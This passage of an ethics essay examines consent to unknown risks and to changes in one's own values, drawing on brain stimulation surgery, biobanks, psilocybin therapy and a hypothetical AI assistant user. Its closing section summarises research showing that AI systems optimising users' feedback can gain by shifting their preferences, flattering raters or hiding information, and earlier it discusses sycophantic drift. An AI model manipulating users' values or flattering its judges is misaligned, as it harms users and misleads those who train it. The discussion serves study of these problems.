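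Dougherty doesn't require people to understand the nature of every risk, however. A person can take responsibility for not understanding what a side effect is, provided she knows that bad outcomes are possible and roughly how likely and how bad they are. A surgeon might convey that an operation has a large chance of minor side effects without being able to explain what they are. Dougherty is thinking of a patient who can't follow an explanation, but the test also works when nobody has an explanation to give. It suggests a better version of step 1, in which a person must know roughly how much she is risking, but not always the nature of the risk.

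The die game fails this test, because the surprise could be a balloon or a beating. Joan's case is mixed. A company could tell her that a large average effect on her well-being in the first month is unlikely, but it couldn't honestly tell her that the unknown effects over a full year are small.

A patient may also have a good reason to accept unknown effects. Villiger (2024) argues in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable* that patients can choose psychedelic therapy by their own values without foreseeing the experience, because they know that they want to escape their present condition and that the treatment is an effective way to do it. *Autonomy Under Ignorance* (Fyfe and Lanphier, 2025) discusses Villiger's more general claim that ignorance nobody can remove need not invalidate consent. Wanting to escape one's condition is a persuasive reason for someone with severe depression, but a weaker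 one for Joan, who had a quarrel with her sister and doubts about her job, and no comparable evidence that an assistant would help with either.

### How doctors asked a patient to accept unknown risks

The Oxford patients had severe chronic pain that other treatments had failed to relieve. From 2007, surgeons placed electrodes in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that affects how unpleasant pain feels. After the surgeons refined the method, 14 of 16 patients reported appreciable benefit during a week-long trial and went on to full implantation. Several still felt the pain but no longer minded it.

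A review later identified six patients with recurring events that looked like seizures. Neurologists examined four of them. Their recurring seizures had begun 12 to 24 months after surgery, so a week's trial could not have revealed the problem. One had also had convulsions at very high settings soon after the operation. Two developed epilepsy that continued even with the stimulator off, although doctors had considered the side effects of stimulation reversible. Both still asked to resume the treatment.

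Maslen and colleagues conclude that doctors could offer this treatment but not recommend it, because its value depends so much on the patient. A writer whose pain keeps her from concentrating might accept the risk of seizures, but a woman who loves driving might refuse because she could lose the right to drive if she had one.

They propose an "augmented consent process", which starts with a separate section of the information form on serious complications seen in earlier patients. Doctors give the number of cases so far and update it whenever a significant new complication appears. They also explain that there are too few cases to predict the patient's own chances, or to know how the complication typically affects people's lives.

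The doctors then ask the patient to imagine in detail what the complication would mean for her. Ordinarily she could rely on other patients' typical experience, but here nobody knows what that is. The doctors encourage her to discuss the complication with a friend or relative and, if possible, with someone who has had it or an expert on what it is like. Maslen and colleagues worry that a person in constant pain will find it easier to picture life without the pain than life with seizures. If a complication affects more than, say, 20 percent of patients, they would keep this exercise even after doctors learn its typical impact.

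People can imagine a seizure because they know what seizures are. Unknown effects required something else, and the team had to find it for one of the patients who had developed epilepsy. She was a candidate for a device that could monitor her seizure threshold while stimulating her brain. Doctors normally used it only in clinical trials.

She received an information sheet, written for her in plain English, that covered the risks and benefits of going ahead and of not going ahead and drew her attention to the unknown risks. The team asked her to study it and discuss it with her partner. They then planned three consultations, two by video call, and spent time with her both alone and with her partner. They asked her to explain the procedure, recall the risks and benefits and the issue of unknown risks, and say whether she wanted to proceed. Her recall was reliable. They documented each session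 and passed the outcome to the surgeons.

Repeated questioning like this would probably catch someone who had agreed on impulse or forgotten the warning. But a patient can remember that there are unknown risks without having any idea how large they are. Maslen and colleagues also described only one patient and did not compare the process with ordinary consent. Much of the case for respecting her choice came from her severe pain, her lack of many alternatives and her first-hand experience of what stimulation could do to her.

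Joan had none of that in January, though a subscription also had lower stakes than brain surgery. A company could still use parts of the process by telling her that some users become less comfortable asking friends for advice, asking her to think about whom she might stop calling, and checking a month later whether she remembers that the effects of long use are unknown.

### Biobanks and the blank cheque

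Biobanks already ask people to let them store blood, tissue and medical information for studies that nobody has planned yet. Many use broad consent, in which donors agree once to a general range of research under stated rules instead of approving each study. Critics object that donors can't give informed consent if they don't know how researchers will use their samples.

Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019), in *Broad consent for biobanks is best*, reply that the critics focus on the wrong risk. Once the biobank has the sample, the donor faces little physical danger, and the main risk is that her private information will leak. This risk depends more on how the biobank is run than on which study uses the sample, so she can understand it when she enrols. *Ethics and biobanks* (2008) similarly argues that general information may be enough if many studies share the same levels of risk and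 benefit.

This helps Joan's company less than it might seem to, because Joan knows that the assistant will answer her questions but not what could happen to her as a result. A donor knows roughly what could happen to her, even though she doesn't know what researchers will do with her sample.

Broad consent has critics too. In *A blank check or a global public good?*, a study of research ethics committee members in Colombia, several participants compared open-ended consent to a blank cheque. Defenders answer that broad consent has limits, unlike "blanket" consent, which allows any use. *Ethics and biobanks* notes that broad consent covers biomedical research but not forensic investigations, parenthood tests or immigration control. However, these limits may weaken over time. According to *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* (2025), broad consent in Europe can last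 up to 30 years, during which laws and research values may change radically.

A donor can also contribute to research she never meant to permit. Mikkelsen and colleagues imagine a woman who agrees to cancer research, assuming it won't involve cloning human tissue. Years later, cloning becomes an important technique in some cancer research, and the biobank hands over her samples because it has no record of why she agreed.

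Philosophers call this a question about the scope of consent, which *The Scope of Consent* (Dougherty 2021) defines as the range of actions that a person permits by consenting. Suppose Taylor asks to surprise Cameron, Cameron agrees, and Taylor throws a punch. Although the punch was a surprise, Cameron could reasonably complain of not having agreed to it. Dougherty explains that people have an implicit idea of what a surprise might involve, and their consent covers only actions of that sort.

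In a harder version, Taylor strokes a tendon in Cameron's forearm and makes the fingers contract, which Cameron never knew was possible. Dougherty finds the arguments closely balanced but leans toward the view that, strictly speaking, nobody can consent to something so unfamiliar, though Taylor may still be allowed to do it because Cameron wanted a new experience.

In *The Scope of Consent*, Dougherty argues that the scope of consent depends on evidence. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, sets out Dougherty's principle that an action falls within someone's consent only if the available evidence sufficiently supports the view that she meant to include it. The evidence that the person receiving consent would have after making the checks they ought to make must also sufficiently support that view. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope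 of Consent*, gives the example of lending a friend a summer house. Whether the friend may bring a dog depends on convention, their past dealings and the owner's known preferences, and the friend can ask the owner.

Woodard objects that the principle is very demanding and would rarely settle a real dispute. Ichikawa objects that failing to check is a separate wrong and doesn't show that consent was missing. If a passing train drowns out someone's "yes", she has still said yes, even though the other person should have asked again. Whether Joan's company lacked her consent or was careless about it, it should have asked her.

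Joan's request for personalised advice reasonably covers blunt answers and advice she won't like. It doesn't cover adjusting the assistant in June to keep her talking longer, even if the terms of service allow "improvements". A slow drift in her values is harder to judge, because the scope of her consent concerns actions and a drift is an effect. If the drift results from the kind of advice she permitted, her consent to it depends on whether she knowingly accepted a risk of about that size.

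### What could limit the cheque

The company could start by describing the range of changes it thinks possible and ruling out some conduct, for example by promising never to tune the assistant to discourage users from seeing other people. Although it can keep promises about its own conduct, it can't guarantee that the effects on a user will stay within that range.

Limiting Joan's permission to three months would reduce her exposure, but stopping on schedule doesn't guarantee that an effect will stop. The Oxford seizures took a year or more to appear, and in two patients the epilepsy outlasted the stimulation.

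Somebody therefore has to watch for effects. Mikkelsen and colleagues want reviewers to check whether each new study falls within the donors' original consent, and they want biobanks to keep donors informed so that donors can use their right to withdraw. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* describes broad consent as consent to governance rather than to research, so the quality of the governance is a large part of what a donor agrees to. An AI company could have an independent group compare each major update with what users agreed to.

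It would also need to track general measures, such as how often users see other people, because nobody can list unknown effects. Even attentive doctors can be slow to see a pattern. In the Oxford case, surgeons and referring doctors treated the seizures over two years, and one patient's seizures went unrecognised for some time.

Joan also needs a real alternative. Dougherty thinks a person must know her other options before she can validly consent, and the Oxford information sheet listed the benefits of refusing. Joan might have chosen an assistant without memory, or one that didn't advise on family disputes. If her only options were to accept everything or go without an assistant, her acceptance is weaker evidence that she was willing to take this particular risk.

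All these limits are more useful in Joan's situation because nothing happened to her all at once. Villiger contrasts a single psychedelic session, which can change someone irreversibly, with gradual changes that people can reconsider at each stage. Jacobs notes that long psychotherapy has the same advantage, because the therapist can disclose things as they come up. In January, Joan could have accepted one month of unknown effects instead of a whole year, and then looked at how it had gone, provided that she could tell what had changed.

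### Ignorance that testing could have reduced

So far, the company's ignorance has looked like bad luck. But a company may not know something because it didn't try to find out.

Dougherty compares two researchers who give patients radium enemas. The first, in 1900, discloses every risk known at the time, which doesn't include the danger of radioactivity. The second, in 2000, knows about the danger and doesn't disclose it. Only the second researcher's patients can complain that the researcher breached a duty to disclose. The duty covers what a researcher can reasonably be expected to know, so a researcher in 2000 who had never heard of radiation would presumably have no excuse either.

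An AI developer falls between someone who hides a known danger and someone who had no way to anticipate one. It hasn't discovered a danger, but it knows which questions are open and has the means to start answering them. If ignorance excused it from disclosing risks, a company could avoid disclosure by not investigating them.

How much testing is reasonable depends on what it would cost and how long it would take. Nobody could expect a company to run a five-year trial before launch, but it could spend a few weeks checking whether the assistant flatters people or sides with them in family quarrels. After launch, it could ask for volunteers, switch on memory for a random half of them, and follow both groups for a year. A company might be honest in saying on launch day that the long-term effects are unknown, but if it said so after two years and millions of users, it would seem to be excusing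 its failure to study them.

The company's failure to test wouldn't automatically invalidate Joan's consent. On Dougherty's account, a breach of the duty to inform invalidates consent only if it explains why the person agreed. If a proper trial would have found nothing, or if Joan would have signed up whatever it found, then the company was negligent but still had her permission. Nobody can tell whether either condition holds, because the company never ran the trial. Since the company could have removed that doubt and Joan couldn't, it seems unfair to resolve it in the company's favour.

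## Consent to a change in one's own values

Suppose the company had run a proper trial and had told Joan in January that people like her usually end the year feeling they owe their families less. She would still have had trouble deciding whether to accept that change. In January she would probably have called it a loss, but in December she thinks that she used to feel guilty over nothing, and she is glad to have stopped. More testing couldn't settle which view should count, because the influence changed the standards she uses to judge it.

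### Vampires and parents

The extreme version of this problem is what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience, which a person can't imagine until she has had it and which changes what she cares about. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of her book on the subject, Paul imagines an offer to turn someone permanently into a vampire with one painless bite. She would be strong, fast and immortal, with new kinds of sensation, but she would have to drink blood and avoid sunlight. All her friends have already accepted, and they love it. In the version that Oxford University Press (2014) published on its blog, they can't explain why: "You'll have to become a vampire to know what it's like."

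She can't decide by consulting her present tastes either. In Jacobs's retelling, someone who loves sunbathing and is vegan on principle would find both repugnant after becoming a vampire.

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that people face the same difficulty when they decide whether to have a first child. They usually try to imagine what having a child would be like and compare that with staying childless. Under the standard theory of rational choice, they would list the possible outcomes of each option, estimate how likely and how good each one is, and pick the option with the highest expected value:

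expected value = (probability of outcome 1 × its value) + (probability of outcome 2 × its value) + …

Paul would accept rough estimates of the values, but she thinks people without children can't make even those. She compares them to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She can't work out what seeing red will be like, so she can't tell whether it will delight or frighten her. Paul concludes that anyone who bases the choice on how she expects parenthood to feel isn't choosing rationally, whichever way she decides.

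A review of *Transformative Experience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this "the argument from radical ignorance". A second problem would remain even without this ignorance. As Villiger explains, a person whose preferences may change no longer knows which preferences to base her decision on. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that using the assistant would certainly lead Joan to a new job and to seeing her sister less, and that life without the assistant has a value of zero.

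| | New job | Seeing her sister less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Joan's values in January | +2 | −5 | −3 |
| By Joan's values in December | +4 | −1 | +3 |

She should refuse by the first row and accept by the second. The formula works with either set of values but doesn't determine which set she should use.

Someone deciding whether to accept a change in their values could ask people who have already been through it. In *Arguing with the Vampire*, Bloom (2019) disagrees with Paul about how much weight such reports deserve, using the examples of vampires, children and durian, a notoriously smelly fruit. Durian seems the easy case because one mouthful won't change a person's priorities, so someone who has never tried it can sensibly rely on friends with similar tastes. Vampires' reports are worth less, since the bite gave them the tastes that make them enjoy being vampires. Jacobs points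 out that even if no vampire regretted the change, this would be less reassuring than it sounds.

Paul accepts such evidence in some cases. Villiger reports that Paul lets people refuse heroin on scientific grounds without trying it, because the science is clear enough about how badly it would turn out for them. But she objects when someone who doesn't want children has one anyway because surveys show that parents are more satisfied. In her view, that person has let experts decide who she will be.

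### What psilocybin does to people's values

Psychedelic-assisted therapy is a more useful case than pregnancy or the imaginary case of becoming a vampire, because it may change a patient's values and a clinician must get the patient's consent first. The patient takes a drug such as psilocybin, the compound in magic mushrooms, under supervision and with psychotherapy. Researchers are testing the therapy for depression, addiction and the distress that comes with a cancer diagnosis.

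Jacobs cites an early pooled analysis of psilocybin studies in which 18 percent of participants reported that their values had changed for the better, 5 percent that they had changed for the worse, and about three-quarters that they had not changed. For relationships with other people, 25 percent reported a change for the better and 7 percent a change for the worse. The participants were healthy volunteers who answered a questionnaire 8 to 16 months after their last session. All of them had taken psilocybin, so the figures don't show how many would have reported a change over the same months without it.

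The volunteers also judged for themselves whether the change was "better" or "worse", and they did so after it had happened. An atheist who came to believe in God and was delighted would count among the 18 percent, even if the idea would have appalled her beforehand.

*Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison group. It analyses a trial, funded by a maker of psilocybin, that randomly assigned 89 healthy people to a 10 mg dose, a 25 mg dose or a placebo. The participants later rated how much various attitudes had changed, from −2 (strong decrease) to +2 (strong increase). After 85 days the average was 0.10 for placebo, 0.49 for 10 mg and 0.47 for 25 mg. People who had taken psilocybin reported more appreciation of life, more self-acceptance and more concern for others. The groups did not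 differ on a standard personality questionnaire.

People usually notice a dose of psilocybin, and those who knew they had taken it may have expected to change. On the values questionnaire, participants also reported how much they had changed, but it would have been better to measure their values before and after. The trial measured empathy and social responsibility this way and found no significant differences between the groups. So there is decent evidence that psilocybin makes people feel that their values have changed, but weaker evidence that it changes their values.

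Jacobs describes a study of people who took psilocybin to stop smoking. They averaged 18 cigarettes a day and had tried to quit seven times before. Many of those who succeeded later described quitting as one of the least important effects of the study. They had volunteered for an experimental drug trial because they badly wanted to quit, and by the end some of them cared more about something else.

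### What a patient can agree to

Jacobs holds that patients can give permission for the treatment but can't choose it by their own values. One reason is that they can't grasp the experience beforehand. Another is that the treatment might change how they value its outcomes, so they wouldn't know how to weigh those outcomes even if a therapist could list them all.

Permission remains valid because people can knowingly agree to risk becoming someone different, as they do when they marry. Jacobs also distinguishes treatments people choose in order to be transformed, such as IVF or gender-affirming surgery, from those where transformation is a likely side effect. A patient with depression would consider psilocybin a success if her symptoms went away and nothing else about her changed. Joan is more like this patient, since she wanted help with a quarrel and a career and didn't ask for a new view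 of family duty.

Jacobs doesn't conclude that the therapy is wrong. If informed consent to the transformation is impossible, doctors can't have a duty to get it, but they should stop using the term for that part of the treatment. They should tell patients that it could be one of the most meaningful experiences of their lives, that some people find it a bad one, and that the illness they came with may later seem minor. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon (2023), in *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine*, consider transformative choices across medicine and also find the principle of informed consent "unequal to the task".

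This is probably too strict a requirement for a choice based on one's own values. A Jehovah's Witness can refuse a blood transfusion because of the values she has, without first working out how she would feel about the decision if she lost her faith. Similarly, an atheist who hears that psilocybin might make her religious can refuse it because she doesn't want to become religious. Her refusal expresses what she cares about, even though she can't imagine belief from the inside or calculate which life would be better.

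On this view, people can use their present values to decide whether to accept a change if they are told at least roughly what it would be, but not if they are told only that they may come out different. Whether a person's present values should settle the choice is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on what she wants for her future values.

### Two attempts to rescue informed consent

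Smith and Sisti (2020) argue in *Ethics and ego dissolution* that telling patients more would solve much of the problem. Consent to an ordinary antidepressant can take a few minutes, because most people mainly want to know about the common and the severe side effects. For psilocybin, Smith and Sisti propose an enhanced process in which the clinician says, for example, "You may become more spiritual—whether or not you currently consider yourself spiritual." The clinician also warns the patient that her family may see her as different and that the drug may work partly by making her more open to suggestion, then asks whether any of these changes would be difficult for her.

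The prompts are meant to stop people from understanding the warning without applying it to themselves. An atheist, for example, may accept that other people on psilocybin feel they have met God, but assume that she would recognise any such feeling as a drug effect. Smith and Sisti also want clinicians to treat the preparatory sessions as part of the consent process, so that she has several chances to think about the warning.

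One reply to the objection that nobody can imagine a psilocybin experience beforehand is that people validly agree to marriages, new jobs, house moves and ordinary psychotherapy without being able to imagine them fully. Villiger accepts the general point but considers these examples too easy, because most of those changes are gradual or reversible, unlike the effects of a psilocybin session. New jobs also resemble old jobs, whereas nothing in ordinary life prepares someone for losing her sense of self.

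Villiger's own defence rests on the patient's wish to escape her present condition. It contrasts her with the blind saxophonist in an example from Paul. The saxophonist is considering surgery that would let him see, but he has built his music and his identity around touch and sound, so sight could ruin something he loves. A person with severe depression has no such attachment to her outlook and wants to be rid of it. Villiger compares her to a trans person who has practically no chance of being happy if she stays as she is. Transition may not make that person happy, but it can hardly make things worse, so she can rationally choose it without knowing the odds.

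The argument needs evidence that the treatment seldom makes things worse. Villiger cites a meta-analysis in which 57 percent of patients responded to psychedelic therapy and 45 percent went into remission. Villiger also cites data from two research centres, where only 0.9 percent of participants had negative symptoms after a session. These results come from small, carefully supervised trials that excluded people at risk of psychosis.

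They also leave out harm from a change in values. A patient who becomes estranged from her religious family because she no longer shares their faith may have no symptoms. One of the two groups behind the 0.9 percent figure appears to be the same 110 volunteers whose answers Jacobs cites, and 5 percent of those who answered said their values had changed for the worse. That is still a small risk for someone with severe depression, but a count of symptoms can't show that a change in values is harmless. Later satisfaction can't show it either, for the same reason that the vampires' reports can't.

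Villiger admits that the defence doesn't cover everyone. Most of the smokers probably weren't desperate to escape their whole way of life, and they turned out not to understand what the treatment would mean for them. Villiger therefore suggests that smokers try more predictable treatments first.

### What carries over to an AI assistant

A psilocybin session takes place on a known date. The patient prepares for it, a clinician stays with her, and her family know when to start looking for differences. Any influence the assistant had on Joan came in small amounts over a year, with no single day her family could look back to. During that year she also had a new job and a long quarrel, either of which could change how someone feels about her family.

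Paul's argument from ignorance is much weaker here. Joan can imagine seeing her sister less, and she has probably had months like that already. If a developer knew that its product tended to have this effect, it could tell her in one ordinary sentence, and she would understand. In this respect, informed consent should be easier to obtain for an assistant than for a psychedelic drug.

The problem of shifting standards still applies in full, because it depends on how much a person's values change, not how fast. A slow change may even be harder to deal with. The psilocybin patient and her husband can compare what she was like before and after, but Joan has no clear point at which to make that comparison.

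Joan's own account of what had changed her would also be less useful. The volunteers in the psilocybin trial knew they had taken a famous mind-altering drug and may have attributed too much of the change in themselves to it. Joan is more likely to make the opposite mistake and attribute her new views to experience or good sense. Glickman and Sharot's participants often failed to notice how much a biased system had affected them. If a researcher asked Joan in December how the assistant had changed her, she might honestly say that it hadn't.

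The distinction between giving Joan reasons and influencing her in other ways also matters when her values change. *Psychedelic unselfing* argues that some changes in values after psychedelics are defensible because the experience gives people new perspectives, and with them reasons to change. It raises more concern about people who absorb the values of those around them during the session, which could amount to a kind of coercion. By that test, Joan's new view of family duty is her own if she weighed a reason for it, however large the change. It is less clearly her own if she absorbed it because every answer the AI gave assumed it.

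Villiger's defence remains a poor fit for Joan, who is closer to the saxophonist, with attachments that she valued and could lose.

Smith and Sisti's prompts would help Joan more, although they depend on knowing which way people tend to change. Psilocybin researchers can say that patients often become more spiritual or feel more connected to others. An AI company could only tell her that she might come to feel she owes her family less, more, or the same, which would tell her almost nothing. But it could still ask her which changes would be difficult for her. In January she might have answered that she would hate to grow apart from her sister. That answer would have been worth keeping, because she would have given it before the assistant could influence it.

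### How small changes add up

The main advantage of gradual change is the chance to reconsider along the way. Smith and Sisti add that a patient in ordinary therapy can use her past sessions as evidence when she decides whether to have more. By this reasoning, Joan was safer than a psilocybin patient because she could have cancelled her subscription at any time during the year.

A person can stop in time only if she notices the change and still objects to it. Jacobs quotes Saks and Golshan on psychoanalysis, which also works slowly. They argue that nobody understands transference, the patient's strong feelings toward the analyst, until it happens, and that by then the patient may be too caught up in it to refuse freely. They compare it to a religious conversion. People imagine they could go back if they didn't like it, but once they have converted, they no longer want to.

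Regular reviews could fail to catch gradual change, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Joan's sense of family duty starts at 80 on a 100-point scale and falls by 3 points a month, and she would object to any change of more than 5 points. If she compares each month only with the month before, she never objects, and after twelve months her score is 44. She accepted each monthly change, but it doesn't follow that she accepted the total change of 36 points, which she would have rejected if it had been proposed at the start.

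If she had compared each month with January instead, she would have objected in the second month, when the total reached 6 points.

The example assumes that every step goes the same way. If each monthly change of 3 points were equally likely to go up or down, most of the changes would cancel out, and after twelve months the typical distance from the starting point would be about 3 × √12, or roughly 10 points, instead of 36. So small influences are mainly a worry when they keep pushing in one direction. A fixed bias in the system could cause this, and so could sycophancy, because an assistant that agrees with whatever Joan already half believes would push her further the way she was leaning. Nobody yet knows whether real drift is more like a steady push in one direction or a series of random changes.

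A person could therefore go through a transformation that nobody chose. Paul's prospective parent may not be able to choose rationally, but she knows she has a choice to make. Joan never faced that choice. She decided one evening in March to ask about a text message from her sister, and another evening to ask about a birthday, and the company may have intended only to give useful answers.

A change in values that a person didn't choose isn't in itself a violation. People drift away from their parents' politics at university, or become harder after ten years in a tough job, and usually nobody has wronged them. But the company asked Joan for permission once, in January, and would like to treat her continued use of the assistant as permission for everything since. Her continued use is weak evidence of consent, because if the assistant changed her values, it also changed how likely she was to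 object.

Comparing her values with those she held in January would give her a better chance to object while she still wanted to. The company could keep her first answers about what she would hate to lose, show them to her every few months, and ask whether they are still true. This would also pick up changes she is happy about, such as getting over a grudge, so a mismatch is only a reason to ask her about it. She may well read her old answer about her sister and say that she was wrong.

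## Which of a person's preferences should decide

Joan's answer to whether the year did her good depends on whether she judges by her January values or her December values. The easiest course for the company is to ask her in December. If she is glad of how she has changed, the company could accept her approval in place of the permission she never clearly gave. This is later endorsement, a person's approval of an influence that has already changed them.

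### Asking afterwards

The idea of "future-oriented consent" comes from the ethics of raising children. Parents restrict children who haven't consented, and Gerald Dworkin, who used the term, suggested in 1972 that they are betting that the child will come to see they were right. Most philosophers who later discussed the idea rejected it, but Chwang (2009) tries to revive it in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*.

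On Chwang's account, consenting to something means not minding it, in the sense of giving up the right to complain or demand compensation. People can take that attitude after the event as well as before. Being glad that something happened is different. Suppose a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and it turns out that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it. The owner may be glad the bag is gone and still want the prankster to pay for it. So even if Joan is glad of her new outlook, she hasn't necessarily given up the right to complain about how she got it.

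In Chwang's strongest example, taken from John Stuart Mill, an officer sees a man about to cross an unsafe bridge and has no time to warn him. The officer may grab him, Chwang says, because the man will probably consent afterwards. That seems right, but the man already didn't want to fall into the river. His approval rests on values he had before the officer touched him, whereas the assistant may have given Joan the values behind hers.

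An obvious objection to later consent is that a scientist could brainwash people into approving of the brainwashing. Chwang replies that brainwashing would also invalidate consent given in advance, so the problem isn't specific to later consent. On this view, approval doesn't count if the process that produced it bypassed the person's reasoning, though Chwang leaves open which processes are acceptable. This is a fair defence of later consent in principle, but it doesn't help Joan's company, which would have to show that she came to approve in an acceptable way, and whether the influence was acceptable was the original question.

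The same problem arose in the debate about nudges. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get a firmly child-free person to adopt. The new parent comes to love the child, learns what the government did, and is glad. The campaign passes Thaler and Sunstein's test because it caused the parent to approve of it.

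In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) distinguishes cases like this from simpler ones, in which people already know what they want or are struggling with self-control. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) accept that the test gives no unique answer for transformative experiences, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. If Joan had never signed up and were still close to her sister, she would probably be glad of that too, so her approval in December is poor evidence that the change was good for her.

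Disapproval would be more informative. If Joan regretted the year even though it had changed the standards she judges it by, the company should take her regret seriously.

### Asking before and after

One natural fix is to require approval at both times. Joan would have objected in January, so the influence on her would fail this test. But in *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that approval at both times isn't enough. His example is a person who slightly prefers becoming a parent to staying child-free. The numbers are how highly this person would rate each life.

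| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding, or after staying child-free | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |

This person prefers parenthood both before and after adopting. But adopting replaces a life they would have rated at 120 with one they rate at 12, so a government that nudged them into adopting would not have made them better off.

Pettigrew's solution comes from *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), a book that Pettigrew wrote after a long period of trying to decide whether to adopt a child. It treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, with the present self choosing on behalf of them all. She should therefore judge each possible life by a weighted average of how her different selves would rate it. With only a present and a future self, this is:

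value of a life = (present self's weight × present self's rating) + (future self's weight × future self's rating)

If the present self gets three-quarters of the weight, life as a parent scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. The child-free life scores 120, so this person shouldn't adopt. Under Pettigrew's revised test, a nudge is legitimate only if the weighted averages favour it both before and after the nudge.

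The method can also justify a change that the present self would reject. In another of Pettigrew's examples, someone rates a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would rate parenthood at 128 after adopting. The weighted average for parenthood is ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, well above the 12 for a child-free life. Pettigrew concludes that the government could legitimately nudge this person to adopt, provided that the later self also gives more weight to itself than to the earlier self.

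That conclusion is worrying if the influence comes from an AI system. With the same weights, parenthood wins whenever the future self would rate it above 24. A system that could make people delighted enough with their new lives could therefore make their future preferences outweigh their current ones. Pettigrew's view offers some protection against this, because people may give little weight to a future self they barely recognise, and none to one whose values they find morally abhorrent.

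But somebody still has to choose the weights. In the earlier example with invented numbers, Joan's January values gave the year a total of −3 and her December values gave it +3. The weighted average is positive if December gets more than half the weight and negative if it gets less, so the result depends on the weights. Pettigrew admits that the weights are hard to discover and that many people have never set any. Where people haven't, Pettigrew thinks it would be an abuse of power for a government to push them toward goals they wouldn't have chosen, and suggests that the same may be true of anyone else with great power over their lives. A company whose AI system talks to Joan every evening might have that kind of power.

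### A model in which the system can change the person who scores it

Developers face this problem whenever they train a system to satisfy people, because training needs a score and the people giving it can change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model of it. They began with a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step and collects rewards, and allowed the reward function to vary. Their notation is:

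- *s*ₜ is the situation at step *t*, and *a*ₜ is what the system does.
- *θ*ₜ is the person's "cognitive state", which covers everything that affects her judgements, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- *R*_θ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) is the score that she would give to a step if she were in state *θ*.
- *T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *θ*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *θ*ₜ, *a*ₜ) is the probability of each next situation and next cognitive state.
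- *π* is the system's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions.

The important feature is that *θ*ₜ₊₁ depends on *a*ₜ. What the system does now can change how the person scores it later.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob hates conspiracy theories but would come to love them if the system showed him some. The system loses 100 points at the first step if it shows them, then gains 100 at each later step. If it maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step, based on his preferences at that step, converting him produces a net gain by the third step. They also proved a more general result for cases where only one change in the person is possible and it is irreversible. If the changed person would give higher average scores than the unchanged person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the change.

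Making the system short-sighted doesn't reliably solve this. Clickbait gets a good score immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it.

An example, again with invented numbers, shows how much depends on who gives the scores. Suppose that Joan, with her old values, rates a weekend with her sister at 6 and a weekend of extra work at 2. With her new values, she would rate them at 4 and 9. Without influence, she spends both weekends with her sister. With influence, she spends the first with her sister, her values change, and she works the second.

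| Who gives the scores | Without influence: X, X | With influence: X, Y | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old self | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 2 = 8 | Without influence |
| Whoever she is at each moment | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 9 = 15 | With influence |
| The new self | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 9 = 13 | With influence |

A rule that requires both selves to agree forbids the influence because the old self scores it 4 points lower, even though the new self scores it 5 points higher.

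Carroll and colleagues compared eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in whose scores the system should maximise.

| Notion | What the system maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's scores at each moment | It can pay to make her easier to please |
| Final reward | The scores she gives to everything at the end | Objections from her earlier selves count for nothing |
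| Initial reward | The scores she would have given at the start | It can lock in her old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The scores she would have given at each step had the system done nothing | It gives up on helping her preferences improve |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her scores at each moment, provided her preferences develop just as they would have without the system | Often the system can do nothing |
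| Myopic reward | Her score for the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | The scores of one "correct" set of preferences | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | No single score: every possible self must find the policy at least as good as inaction, and no other such policy may be better for one self and at least as good for the rest | Often only inaction qualifies |

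Final reward, which scores an outcome by the preferences a person has at the end, has been compared to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people judge answers after reading them. A system trained this way can score higher by flattering its judges or hiding information from them. In the illustration, the old self remains if nothing influences her, and she scores the outcome 12. If the system influences her, the new self scores the outcome 13, so the system would choose to influence her.

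Scoring everything by a person's original preferences means that changing the person can't change the score, but it doesn't make the approach safe. If someone starts therapy with unhealthy patterns of thought that he endorses, a chatbot trained to satisfy his initial preferences may encourage them. The approach also doesn't always prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it once he became one. A system that acted on his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

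They designed ParetoUD, the agreement rule, to allow influence that everyone concerned would welcome. For example, if Joan's old self had rated Y at 7 but lacked the skill to do it, the rule would allow a system to teach her. But they found that the rule is often too cautious to be useful. It may also be less safe than it looks, because it would allow the change in Pettigrew's example of the unhappy parent. Both the parent's selves prefer parenthood, so neither objects, even though the rating of the life they are actually living falls from 120 to 12.

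Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight notions either risks causing influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no straightforward solution. They still hope that AI systems can make acceptable trade-offs, since people manage to help friends whose preferences change without needing a theory of how to do it. Their deliberately simple examples prove that each notion can fail, but don't show how often it would fail with real users.

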